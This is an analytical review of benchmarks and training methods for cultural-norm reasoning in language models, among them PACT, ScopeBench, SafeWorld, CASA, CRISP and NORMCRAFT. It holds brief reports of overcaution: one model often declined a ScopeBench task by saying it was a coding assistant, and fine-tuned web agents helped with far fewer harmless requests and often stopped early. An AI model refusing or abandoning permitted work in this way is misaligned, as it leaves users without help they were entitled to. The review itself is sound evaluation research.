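Four annotators checked 200 items and found 96% of the preferences plausible, but they weren't asked to check whether the norms were accurate. That matters most for the 815 NormAd stories labeled "neutral", which were unrelated to their assigned rule, so GPT-4o had to infer a norm. Borah and colleagues say they removed items flagged by a language model, yet the total above includes every usable scenario.

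### Which models defer to the norm

The main test covers five small open models and GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows how often each allowed the preference.

| Model | CultureAtlas scenarios | NormAd scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 23.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.2% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.6% |

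Borah and colleagues call Llama and GPT "preference-permissive", but both chose the norm more than half the time. The ranking of models is the same for both sources, except that DeepSeek and OLMo trade places. The percentages are less certain than the ranking, because another table in the paper lists Llama at 74% to 78%, with no explanation for the difference.

On NormAd scenarios, models allowed the personal preference much more often when both people held it. Llama allowed it in 35% of cases when only the actor held it, 37% when only the receiver did and 75% when both did. Larger versions of the open models, with 24 to 70 billion parameters, averaged 1.9%, 8.7% and 26.2%, so they favored the norm about three-quarters of the time even when both people wanted to ignore it. The results for C2, the receiver-only condition, are harder to interpret because the prompt describes the second option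 as the actor following "their personal preference", although the only preference listed is the receiver's.

Some of the models' choices are hard to defend. In a scenario about a dinner in Korea, the norm is to accept a cigarette and smoke with the group, and the preference is to decline politely and keep chatting. Qwen allowed the refusal every time and Llama in 97% of cases, but Mistral never did. The strength of a preference made little difference. On average, models allowed strong preferences, such as those involving health, safety or privacy, 23.5% of the time, compared with 24.4% for minor conveniences. The subject of the preference mattered more. Models allowed 29.9% of preferences about taste, style or identity, but only 18.5% of those about comfort or habit. They allowed preferences about health, diet or safety only slightly more often (25.7%) than those about convenience or efficiency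 (22.5%), although good advice should give a health concern much more weight than a wish to save time. The researchers sorted the preferences by keyword, so all these categories are rough.

High rates of norm-following may partly reflect how the prompt presents the norm. PACT's main prompt names the country and labels one option as the cultural expectation. Arif and colleagues found that when a prompt stated a true norm without naming the country, 76% to 82% of the models' free-form advice matched the norm. Naming the country as well raised this to between 93% and 96%, and almost all of the gain came from norms that went against the models' default answers.

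PACT's results also show that Mistral doesn't have a fixed ranking of culture above preference. In a second test, Borah and colleagues gave the models survey questions that didn't identify either option as the norm. When asked what it would personally do, Mistral allowed the preference in 43% of cases, up from less than 1% in the main test. The scenarios and the question also differed between the two tests, so the missing norm label can't explain the whole change.

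Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, moved the models in different directions. Llama shifted furthest toward allowing preferences and Qwen moved slightly the same way, while DeepSeek and especially Mistral became more norm-following. Meta says it trained Llama's assistant version on human preferences for helpfulness and safety, which might encourage the model to treat a stated wish as something to help with. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that this is a guess, because developers' descriptions of their models don't include the full training data or what the training rewarded.

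### More freedom in Australia than in Bangladesh

Country context shifted the models' choices by 7.8 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 point for age and 0.7 for gender. Models gave slightly more freedom to younger people and to women. The country effect isn't quite comparable to the other two, because the researchers tested each scenario with every combination of age and gender, keeping the norm the same, but scenarios in different countries involve different norms. A country can look strict because its scenarios happen to be about religion or family duty.

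In a cleaner test that changed only the actor's country, models allowed the preference in 12.2% of cases when both people came from the same country and in up to 16.7% when the actor was a foreigner. This seems sensible, since hosts often forgive a visitor who doesn't know the custom.

Models' responses allowed the most freedom to depart from the local norm in Western and Latin American settings, and less in most of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. Llama's responses were most permissive for Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and favored the norm most strongly for Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia.

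Some of this could be accurate. Borah and colleagues cite a 2011 study of 33 nations that distinguished "tight" societies, which have strong norms and tolerate little deviation, from "loose" ones. But a model would need accurate information about which norms are strict in which places, and even the much stronger models that Eriksson and colleagues tested were poor at estimating how norms differ between societies.

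PACT's human study doesn't support the regional pattern either. Indian and British participants both allowed the preference in 23.9% of their own choices, slightly more often than Americans did. Those choices cover scenarios in several countries, so they don't measure how strict norms are within India. The models' pattern probably combines some real differences with a stereotype that they apply too broadly. A user in Bangladesh could then get more conformist advice than one in Australia for no good reason.

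### What people would do and what they think is appropriate

For the human study, Borah and colleagues recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States through Prolific, an online survey platform. The study used 63 scenarios, all from NormAd, so it did not include the sauna scenario. Each participant read seven scenarios and answered two questions about each: "What would you personally do if you were the actor?" and "What would most people in this situation consider appropriate?" That would produce 2,800 answers, but the researchers report 4,098 valid judgments without explaining the difference. Participants also rated the importance of the norm and the preference, so the total may include some of those ratings.

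The second question concerns other people's approval, much like Bicchieri's normative expectations. The difference between the answers is the norm-personal gap:

Δ = p(personal) − p(norm)

where p(personal) is the share of participants who would follow the preference themselves, and p(norm) is the share who think most people would consider that appropriate.

| Participants from | Own choice: allow preference | Appropriate: allow preference | Gap (points) |
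|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 |

A positive gap means people would take more liberties than they think others approve of. In one Brazilian scenario, a host offers coffee to a guest who would rather avoid caffeine late in the day. Only 20% of participants would accept the coffee themselves, but 80% thought most people would consider accepting the appropriate choice. If Brazilians in general felt this way, many guests would be drinking coffee only because they overestimate how much refusing would matter. These percentages may come from as few as five people, though.

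A negative gap means people hold themselves to the norm more strictly than they think others require. The gaps don't follow the usual division between individualist and collectivist countries. The United States scores highest of the five on Hofstede's individualism scale, yet Americans were slightly less willing to follow the preference themselves than to call it appropriate.

### Disagreement is highest at home

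Borah and colleagues measured agreement as the share of participants who chose the more common answer. If 70% choose one option, agreement is 70%.

| Scenario set in | Would follow the norm | Consider the norm appropriate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| A close country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
| A far country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

When judging their own country, participants rejected the documented norm as the appropriate choice about 31% of the time. This result challenges any test that assumes everyone in a country accepts NormAd's rules.

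The reason people agree more about other countries is less clear. Borah and colleagues suggest that people see more variety within their own group and use simpler ideas about outsiders. The survey instructions may also have contributed, because they identified one option as the local expectation. Someone from Nepal might doubt that the option is expected there, while someone who knows little about Nepal has no reason to. Small groups also inflate this measure of agreement. When opinion is evenly split, groups of five average 69% agreement and groups of three average 75%, so the comparison is fair only if the groups were about the same size.

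Customs can also differ between regions of the same country. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people from each of five Indian regions 611 questions about everyday customs. They recorded an answer for a region only if at least four of its five participants agreed. All five regions had a recorded answer for 132 questions, and those answers matched on 52 of them (39.4%).

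The researchers matched answers strictly, which probably exaggerates the differences. For the most common gift to new parents, they counted "jewelry" in the north and "bangles" in the south as different answers. Five people also can't represent a region of India, and many of the questions ask what people do, not what they approve of. Even so, there were few questions on which every region agreed internally, which suggests that dividing India into five regions would leave a lot of disagreement unexplained.

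If southern Indians mostly give bangles and eastern Indians mostly give clothes, a dataset can record a separate norm for each region. Regional norms won't help with the kind of disagreement in PACT, such as when neighbors disagree about whether a guest may refuse coffee. The dataset then needs to record how many people hold each view.

### How a model can match every majority and miss the people

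A majority label hides that division. The invented example below shows the share of people who would follow a norm in four situations, and how often two models choose the norm when researchers ask them repeatedly.

| Situation | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take off shoes at the door | 95% | 100% | 55% |
| Wait for the host before eating | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| Accept a cup of coffee | 60% | 100% | 80% |
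| Help clear the table | 55% | 100% | 95% |
| Average | 72.5% | 100% | 72.5% |

Both models favor the majority's choice in every situation, so a test based on majority labels would give each of them a perfect score. But Model A always chooses to help clear the table, although 45% of people wouldn't, and its rates differ from people's by an average of 27.5 points. Model B matches people's overall average exactly, but its choices are mixed on shoes, where people nearly all agree, and nearly always the same on the table, where people are divided. Its average error is 30 points.

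Borah and colleagues define a measure that should expose such errors, the average distance between the model's rate and the human rate on each item. However, their published figures for models without an assigned persona match the difference between overall rates instead. Llama, for example, allowed the preference in 24.4% of its personal choices and has a reported error of 0.030, which implies a human rate of 27.4%. The same rate reproduces the other five models' errors to within rounding. Model B would have an error of zero if it were calculated from overall rates, so Llama's low error doesn't show that it matched people on particular scenarios.

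A separate measure looks at whether models waver on the same items that divide people. Let h be the share of people who follow the norm on an item and m the share of a model's answers that do. The researchers calculate

human agreement = max(h, 1 − h)

model agreement = max(m, 1 − m)

and correlate the two across items. Model B's correlation in the example is −0.95. A model that always gives the same answer has no variation to correlate, so the researchers asked each model to answer as people of different countries and demographic groups. The best correlation, for GPT-5.4-mini, was 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in human agreement.

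This shows that models playing different people don't reproduce human disagreement. They may still be able to estimate it, because nobody asked them for the split. A model might correctly estimate that 40% of people would refuse the coffee and still give the same answer for every persona. Asking directly for the percentages would be a better test of that ability.

Other studies find related problems. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models and people on real-life moral dilemmas. Models matched human judgments where people largely agreed but failed to capture the range of views where they didn't, and they relied on a narrower set of values. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology for estimating how far a group shares the same answers. Across ten countries in the World Values Survey, models often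 either showed too little consensus or greatly exaggerated it. Because the errors run in both directions, adding variety to models' answers wouldn't be enough to fix the problem.

### Two options and an invented preference

PACT's results also depend on who wrote the preferences and who answered the survey. GPT-4o wrote the preferences, which are plausible, but perhaps no one in the study held them. A person's real reason for breaking a norm may also be much stronger than a phrase of 18 words or fewer can convey. The participants were online survey takers in five countries, and the scenarios were mainly in English. This could especially affect the results from India and Brazil, where people who answer surveys in English are unlikely to be typical.

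The forced choice also creates a technical problem, because a model's answer can depend on the order of the options. In a check of the survey questions, OLMo chose the norm in 42% of personal choices when the norm was option A and 88% when it was option B. The researchers randomized the order in the full benchmark, which keeps this from favoring one side overall. But the 46-point difference is far larger than the average effect of country, age or gender, so a single answer from such a model is weak evidence of how it weighs norms and preferences.

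Real situations also allow more than two responses, as Borah and colleagues acknowledge. In the sauna example, the guest could ask his host, who might also prefer a towel. That good answers can fall outside the two options matters more now that researchers have reused PACT's norms as training data.

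## ScopeBench: telling local norms from universal ones

Every norm in PACT belongs to a particular country, and the model only has to weigh it against a preference. ScopeBench, by Liang and colleagues, tests whether a model can tell who a norm applies to. People in China avoid standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice because it resembles a funeral ritual, but a family in Peru can ignore the custom. By contrast, the prohibition of torture applies in both countries.

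The dataset has 3,323 norms, of which 975 carry the label "universal" and 2,348 the label "specific", meaning that they belong to one of 49 countries. A model can make three kinds of error with them:

- Scope inflation imposes a local custom on everyone, such as telling the Peruvian family that upright chopsticks are offensive everywhere.
- Scope deflation treats a universal protection as local, such as describing the ban on torture as a Western custom.
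- Scope displacement assigns a norm to the wrong country, such as attributing the chopstick rule to Italy.

### Where the norms and labels come from

The specific norms come from a survey of people in the countries concerned and from existing collections such as SafeWorld. The survey asked respondents for behavior that people in their culture consider acceptable or unacceptable but outsiders might not know about, so it favors distinctive customs, as NormAd does. Coverage is uneven, with 388 norms for Indonesia, 202 for Russia and four for Iran.

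The universal norms come from 20 sources, which fall into six groups.

| Source of universal norms | Norms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 290 | 30% |
| Other AI safety tests and standards | 201 | 21% |
| Human-rights treaties and other international law | 176 | 18% |
| Social Chemistry 101 | 156 | 16% |
| Medical ethics standards | 100 | 10% |
| Psychological theories of values | 52 | 5% |

Three annotators saw each candidate norm with its source and proposed label, and said whether they agreed with the label. The researchers kept a norm if at least two of the three agreed, and discarded 1,022 of 4,345 candidates. Three agree-or-disagree votes can't end in a tie, so at least two annotators must have rejected each discarded norm's label. The researchers describe these norms as ambiguous cases that three people could not resolve, but some may simply have had the wrong label.

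Many of the discarded norms were probably the hardest cases. A sample of them included hospitality customs, respect for family and religious dietary etiquette, where a widely shared value takes a local form. ScopeBench therefore leaves out most contested cases by design, and only 85 of the norms it kept (2.6%) have a split vote.

Showing annotators the proposed label probably also raised agreement. When two people labeled 100 of the retained norms from scratch, their agreement on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78. If both used the two labels equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and

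observed agreement = 0.5 + 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.89

They disagreed on about 11 norms in 100, even though the researchers had already removed the most doubtful ones.

### What "universal" means

Liang and colleagues define a universal norm as one that binds everyone, with no exemption for any culture. But their instructions to annotators describe a standard that people broadly recognize and uphold across cultures, and their prompt for models describes one that applies across most human societies. A norm can be universal under one of these definitions but not another. The prohibition of torture meets the first definition even where governments ignore it, because it still binds them. People in nearly every society greet a host on arrival, but few people would call that a duty that binds every culture.

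Psychologists use the idea differently. Elliot Turiel proposed that people treat moral rules as applying to everyone in similar circumstances. A child who thinks it's wrong to push someone off a swing at her own school should think it wrong at other schools too. On this account, a norm's scope depends on whom its holders think it applies to, not on how many people hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* covers a long debate over whether people separate moral rules from conventions in this way. The difference matters for ScopeBench's 211 religious norms, which are all labeled "specific" even though believers may think some of them apply to everyone.

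Human-rights texts give the strongest support for the label "universal", because governments from many regions have adopted them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophical and legal traditions dispute that even these rights are universal. Whether such rights should override local norms is a separate question. A stricter check would also use regional agreements. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared models' survey answers with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and with Asian, Arab and African charters. A norm that appears in all four texts is more plausibly universal than one that appears in a single text.

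Social Chemistry 101 and ETHICS are weaker sources, and together they supply 46% of the universal norms. Forbes and colleagues limited Social Chemistry 101 to English-speaking North America. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, collected ETHICS from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Some of the Social Chemistry rules may not hold in other cultures. When CH-Wang and colleagues compared Social Chemistry rules with Chinese norms, 29% of the related pairs contradicted each other, though not always because the two countries differ.

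On the other hand, ETHICS is limited to clear-cut cases, and Indian annotators matched 93.9% of its labels for commonsense morality. ScopeBench's annotators, who had varied cultural backgrounds, also reviewed every item. Most of the 446 norms may well be widely shared. Being widely shared fits the definition the annotators received, but it doesn't show that no culture can be exempt from a norm.

### The same models in three formats

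ScopeBench has four tasks, three of which ask about a norm directly:

1. **Label.** The model sees only the norm and calls it universal or specific.
2. **Multiple choice.** The model chooses among four countries, "universal" and "none of the above". For a specific norm, the countries are the recorded source, one from the same region and two from other regions.
3. **Country by country.** The model answers a separate yes/no question about whether the norm is specifically tied to each of the same four countries.

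Liang and colleagues tested 21 models, and the table shows error rates for four of them. The deflation rate is a percentage of universal norms, while the inflation and displacement rates are percentages of specific norms.

| Error (%) | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.7 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflation, label | 70.0 | 0.5 | 23.2 | 13.0 |
| Deflation, multiple choice | 19.5 | 18.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
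| Deflation, country by country | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Inflation, label | 3.4 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Inflation, multiple choice | 5.4 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Inflation, country by country | 10.7 | 33.0 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| Displacement, multiple choice | 23.8 | 30.7 | 19.3 | 20.0 |
| Displacement, country by country | 52.2 | 34.2 | 57.2 | 61.9 |

In the label task, deflation reached 70%, while inflation never passed 8%. The pattern reversed in the country-by-country format, where inflation reached 33% and deflation never passed 2%. GPT-4.1 therefore appears to relativize norms to an extreme degree in the label task but almost never does so country by country.

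Doubtful labels can't fully explain GPT-4.1's 70%. Even if it classified every norm from ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101 as specific, it must also have classified about 45% of the rest that way, and those come from human-rights law, medical ethics and similar sources.

### Why the dominant error reverses

Liang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the options on display. A list of countries tempts a model to pick one even for a universal norm, and questions about one country at a time remove the "universal" option altogether. This is plausible, but the definition of inflation also changes between the formats:

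multiple choice: specific norms that the model calls universal / all specific norms

country by country: specific norms that the model ties to at least one wrong country / all specific norms

Suppose a model attributes the chopstick rule to both China and Japan. When each country is assessed separately, this counts as inflation, even though the model has not treated the rule as universal. In the multiple-choice format, choosing Japan instead of China would count as displacement.

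The definition of deflation also changes between the two formats. In multiple choice, any answer other than "universal" counts as deflation, including "none of the above". In the country-by-country format, an answer counts only if it ties the norm to one of four listed countries. A model that wrongly considers free speech an American value will pass if the list is Kenya, Peru, Japan and Poland.

The yes/no format also rewards caution. A model that always answered "no" would have no inflation or deflation, but it would miss the recorded country every time, so its displacement rate would be 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leans this way, with 4.4% inflation and 64.7% displacement, while Llama 4 Maverick answers "yes" much more readily. Displacement is the largest error for all 21 models in both formats that measure it, so the reversal concerns only inflation and deflation.

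A result from a single format is therefore weak evidence that a model is prone to one kind of scope error. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found the same weakness in survey-based tests of culture. Reversing the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. An earlier study had concluded that GPT-4o valued lives differently by nationality. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. They tested models from 2024, but ScopeBench also shows large format effects in newer ones.

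ScopeBench could separate the effect of format from that of scoring by counting the same mistake the same way throughout. It also needs an answer for norms that several countries share.

### Customs that cross borders

The chopstick taboo is a good example. ScopeBench ties it to China, but people in Japan also observe it, for the same reason, its association with funerals. If Japan is one of the listed countries, a model that answers that the taboo applies there is right about Japanese manners but is marked as making an inflation error. Religious norms raise the same problem, since Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia share a majority religion but each have their own list of specific norms.

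The annotators checked whether a norm was specific or universal, but a neighboring country could still share a norm they marked as specific. The researchers chose one wrong option from the same region as the correct country to make the test harder, which raises the chance that the "wrong" country has the same custom.

In the yes/no format, all 21 models tied norms to this neighbor more often than to the distant countries. Liang and colleagues conclude that models can roughly locate a custom but can't distinguish nearby countries. In multiple choice, they found this pattern in only 13 models, but they compared one neighbor with two distant countries combined. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, chose the neighbor for 15.2% of specific norms and the two distant countries for 15.5% in total, or about half as often per country on average. When compared per country, every model chose the neighbor more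 often.

Human annotators made the same choices, picking the neighbor for 8% of norms and the two distant countries for 4% combined. Either imprecise knowledge or customs that neighboring countries share would produce this pattern. Finding out how much each contributes would require checking the norms with residents of the neighboring countries.

### Judging statements with a scope error

The fourth task is meant to simulate conversations. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, wrote 5,671 statements, each with one scope error. The tested model had to say whether each statement was culturally accurate and explain why. GPT-5.5 then judged the answer appropriate, evasive or harmful, where "harmful" means the model accepted the statement or added further wrong guidance. This is closer to fact-checking than to conversation, because no one is asking for advice.

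Harmful-response rates ranged from 29.0% for o3-mini to 51.2% for DeepSeek V3. This range excludes Claude Haiku 4.5, which often declined the task on the grounds that it was a coding assistant. Rates also varied greatly by type of error.

| Error in the statement | Statements | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Universal norm presented as local | 975 | 48–87% |
| Local norm assigned to a neighboring country | 2,348 | 44–71% |
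| Local norm presented as universal | 2,348 | 4–17% |

A statement that ties a universal norm to one country can be true, so the first row is less alarming than it looks. "People in Sweden consider torture wrong" is accurate even though people elsewhere agree. It becomes false only if it implies that the view is peculiar to Sweden. GPT-5.5 was instructed to imply something like this subtly and plausibly, so a model could reasonably take some of the statements at face value.

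This may also explain why accuracy in the label task didn't predict the harmful-response rate (correlation 0.09). Llama 4 Maverick labeled 99.5% of universal norms correctly but accepted or mishandled 74% of the statements that localized them. A model can correctly label the rejection of torture as a universal norm and still agree that Swedes reject torture, so these results may not show the gap between knowledge and behavior that Liang and colleagues see.

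Statements about neighboring countries affect the overall rate most because there are so many of them. They account for about 63% of o3-mini's harmful responses. If a quarter of these statements were true of the neighbor and o3-mini accepted all of those, excluding them would lower its harmful-response rate from 29% to about 21%. The actual share of true statements is unknown, so the published rates are better read as agreement with ScopeBench's labels than as the frequency of harmful advice.

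Using GPT-5.5 as both writer and judge seems to have been a smaller problem. On 200 responses, its verdicts matched human annotators' 87% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok-3 each rejudged 10,500 responses, the ranking of models barely changed and no model's rate moved by more than 5.8 points. Grok-3 is a particularly useful check because its developer, xAI, had no model in the test. However, the judging prompt labels the statement as wrong and describes the error, so agreement among the judges can't reveal whether GPT-5.5 wrote some true statements by accident.

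### Asking about rights directly

*Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (Javed, Yanni et al., 2025) tested for deflation more directly, asking seven models open-ended questions about whether people from 205 national and ethnic groups should have particular rights. None of the models hedged about torture or slavery. GPT-4.1 deflated 70% of universal norms in ScopeBench's label task. In this test, it gave at least one answer that didn't affirm the right for only 2.9% of the groups, and at least one hedged answer for 10.7%. The two tests use different norms, but the contrast suggests that a model may call a norm "specific" when asked to classify it and still uphold it when asked about actual people.

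Models hedged most about the right to take part in elections. Four of the seven models also hedged more often when the question named certain groups. ScopeBench does not test for this kind of error, in which a model accepts that a right is universal but supports it less firmly for some groups.

ScopeBench also leaves out whether a norm for people applies to a model. *Cultural Compass* (2026) proposes a classification that separates norms between people from norms for human-AI settings. For example, a model can explain the chopstick rule to diners in China, but the rule applies only to the diners because the model doesn't eat.

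## Training models on norm collections: SafeWorld, CASA, CRISP and NORMCRAFT

Developers can also train models on norm collections, so that the norms affect answers to ordinary users as well as test scores. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 375 papers on culture and language technology and found that fine-tuning language models was by far the most common training method. A developer can give a model answers to imitate, reward the answers a judge prefers, or train a second model to supply the relevant norm. In each case someone has to choose the norm that a good answer should reflect, and researchers often take it from an existing collection.

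### Advice and web agents in 2024

Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *SafeWorld*, wanted models to give advice that respects local customs and laws. For example, a green hat is a harmless present in many countries but suggests infidelity in China. GPT-4-turbo wrote 100 guidelines for each of the 50 most populous countries, then added regional variants. Three people from the country reviewed each custom, but to save money, only language models, including GPT-4-turbo itself, checked the laws. The final test has 2,342 questions of four types, which GPT-4-turbo wrote from the guidelines.

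| The user's situation | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Breaks a guideline of a named place | Point out that guideline |
| Breaks guidelines in some places, but the user names none | Cover the places where it would cause trouble |
| Compares two groups' norms, or imposes one group's norms on another | Decline to answer directly |
| Follows the local guideline | Help, without raising an alarm |

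The third row is debatable, because someone choosing a present for a couple from two countries has a good reason to compare their customs. Yin and colleagues based the first three types on a survey of 21 people. The 11 existing models they tested gave the required type of response 27% to 30% of the time, barely better than picking one of the four at random.

Two other measures concern the content of the answer:

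coverage = reference guidelines that the answer mentions / all reference guidelines

faithfulness = mentioned guidelines that match the reference / all guidelines that the answer mentions

Suppose the reference is the rule about green hats, and an answer warns about the hat, recommends presenting gifts with both hands and says that red wrapping paper is lucky. The answer has a coverage of 1 and a faithfulness of 1/3. The two extra pieces of advice lower its faithfulness even if they are true.

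The researchers trained Zephyr, a small open model, by direct preference optimization on 45,746 pairs of answers. The rejected answer in each pair either was the wrong type of response, such as helping with the purchase without a warning, or cited a false guideline, such as a claim that green hats offend the elderly. Coverage rose from 16.7% to 52.1%, and the share of responses of the right type rose from 27.8% to 47.3%. The trained model's faithfulness was 14.9%, below GPT-4-turbo's 16.2%, although Yin and colleagues say that it beat GPT-4-turbo in every respect.

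*Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks on web pages. Its benchmark, CASA, covers online shopping and discussion forums in 17 countries. In one task, the user wants a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. The agent should warn the user that a clock is an unlucky gift there. In another version, the user asks only for a gift, but every item on the shop's page is a clock.

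Models recognized far fewer norm violations as agents than in ordinary chat. GPT-4o recognized the broken norm in 57% of forum questions when it simply answered them, but in only 8% when it had to navigate a website. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 10,000 questions based on CultureBank, with answers written by GPT-4o. This raised its recognition of unsuitable shopping requests from 20% to 38% in chat, but the rate fell from 12% to 10% when the model acted as a shopping agent. Without fine-tuning, better instructions and two culturally sensitive examples in the prompt raised GPT-3.5's rate on the shopping agent task to 45%.

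Training also had side effects. As an agent on a forum, a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 1,000 examples helped properly with 44% of harmless requests, down from 83% before fine-tuning. These figures are uncertain because GPT-4o judged helpfulness and the researchers compared only ten of its judgments with people's. When the shop's page offered only unsuitable items, the version trained on 10,000 examples chose an item 7% of the time, compared with 25% for the original. But when Qiu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the fine-tuned models had often searched for a phrase from the request without considering whether it met the user's need, or had stopped early. A low violation rate is therefore poor evidence that an agent understood the norms, since an agent that gives up also breaks few of them.

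### CRISP: scoring answers against a hidden norm

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model for etiquette. It began with 1,636 norms, 725 of them from NormAd. DeepSeek extracted the rest from the correct answers to two quizzes about culture and food. GPT-5.5 then wrote up to three scenarios for each norm. The final dataset has 4,192 scenarios from 19 cultures.

The scenarios do not state the norm, so the model has to recommend an action knowing only the country and the situation. In one, a departing employee in Germany receives a gift at a workplace farewell, and the reference norm is to open it immediately in front of everyone.

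One copy of GPT-5.5 tried each scenario without seeing the norm, and another compared its answer with the norm. If the answer didn't fit, further copies rewrote the scenario, for up to five rounds. This removes badly written scenarios, but it probably also removes ones where a sensible reader might recommend something else, because the procedure rewrites or discards any scenario for which GPT-5.5 doesn't give the expected answer.

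For the reward model's training data, ten language models answered the scenarios, and the researchers added answers of deliberately varied quality. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, saw the reference norm and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers then paired better and worse answers to the same scenario. If the reward model gives them the scores r⁺ and r⁻, its probability of preferring the better one is

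P = σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and training minimizes the average of

loss = −log P

If the better answer scores 2 and the worse one 1, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Minimizing the loss therefore raises the better answer's score and lowers the worse one's. The loss depends on which answer GPT-5.6 Sol rated higher, but not by how much, so a pair it scored 5 and 1 has the same effect as a pair it scored 5 and 4.

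A reward model can improve answers without changing the model that writes them. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a question and the reward model picks one. Yuan and colleagues tested this on NormCompass, their own set of 222 scenarios, where GPT-5.6 Sol again scored the answers. With N = 16, the answers picked by their larger reward model averaged 3.92, compared with 3.60 for a random choice. The best general reward model they tested, which is about 17 times as large, reached 3.83. On CultureForest, a separate test that shares two authors with CRISP, the reward model's choices scored 60.2, compared with 56.9 for a random choice, and all seven general reward models did worse than random.

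The researchers also used the reward model for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and its training favors the answers that earn more reward. Their method, group relative policy optimization, has the model write eight answers to each scenario and compares them with one another. Answer i, with reward Rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

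Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. In a second version, labeled "norm supervision" in the table, another model sees the reference norm and adds a bonus when the answer's stated reasons draw on it.

| Model | NormCompass: before | CRISP reward | With norm supervision | CultureForest: before | CRISP reward | With norm supervision |
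|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.27 | 3.69 | 3.86 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.01 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.29 | 3.02 | 3.09 | 39.9 | 51.8 | 53.7 |

All three models improved on CRISP's own test, but the results on CultureForest are weaker. Qwen3-8B did not improve with the reward and scored lower with norm supervision. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to answers in the wrong format. Among valid answers, its score rose slightly, from 60.7 to 61.2. The DeepSeek model's large gains also came partly from learning the format. Norm supervision improved its NormCompass score by 0.80 across all answers, but by 0.52 among valid ones.

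The benefit depended on whether the model already knew the norm. The CRISP reward raised the average score of valid answers from 2.29 to 3.17 in scenarios where the original model's reasons had missed the norm, but the average fell from 4.77 to 4.44 where the original had clearly identified it. Some of this is probably chance, because the researchers grouped the scenarios by one answer from the original model, and an unusually good answer is likely to be followed by a worse one even without training. Still, there is no sign that the reward helped with norms the models already knew.

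### NORMCRAFT: one model for the norm, another for the answer

*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. A norm generator reads the user's question and writes up to three relevant norms. A separate responder answers using the question and those norms. The responder is frozen, meaning its parameters don't change, so one generator can assist many different models.

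The generator is Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned on 1,290 examples based on 610 norms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote scenarios in which someone is about to act, has followed the norm, or has broken it. In one example of a broken norm, a visitor in Iraq follows the host into a side room after a meal, and the generator should reply that visitors there stay with the family group. Training on all three kinds of scenario should teach the generator not to mistake one person's behavior for the local expectation.

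Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 483 of SafeWorld's questions about customs, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the judge. They simplified coverage to the share of answers that mention the reference norm at least once, so their scores are not comparable with the 52.1% that Yin and colleagues reported. Two people also scored the answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had written them. Qwen3.5-4B generated the answers in every row.

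| Setup | Coverage, judge | Faithfulness, judge | Coverage, people | Faithfulness, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responder alone | 52.4% | 31.7% | 51.0% | 27.5% |
| Responder fine-tuned on good answers | 58.8% | 39.1% | 55.0% | 36.5% |
| With untrained generator | 72.7% | 43.4% | – | – |
| With untrained generator and three examples | 74.1% | 49.3% | 75.0% | 47.6% |
| With trained generator | 76.8% | 53.2% | 73.0% | 45.8% |

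Coverage was 18 points higher with the trained generator than with direct fine-tuning, but little of this advantage came from training on norms. Adding the untrained generator accounted for 20.3 points of the total 24.4-point improvement in coverage. The generator is also more than twice the size of the responder, which may explain part of the advantage.

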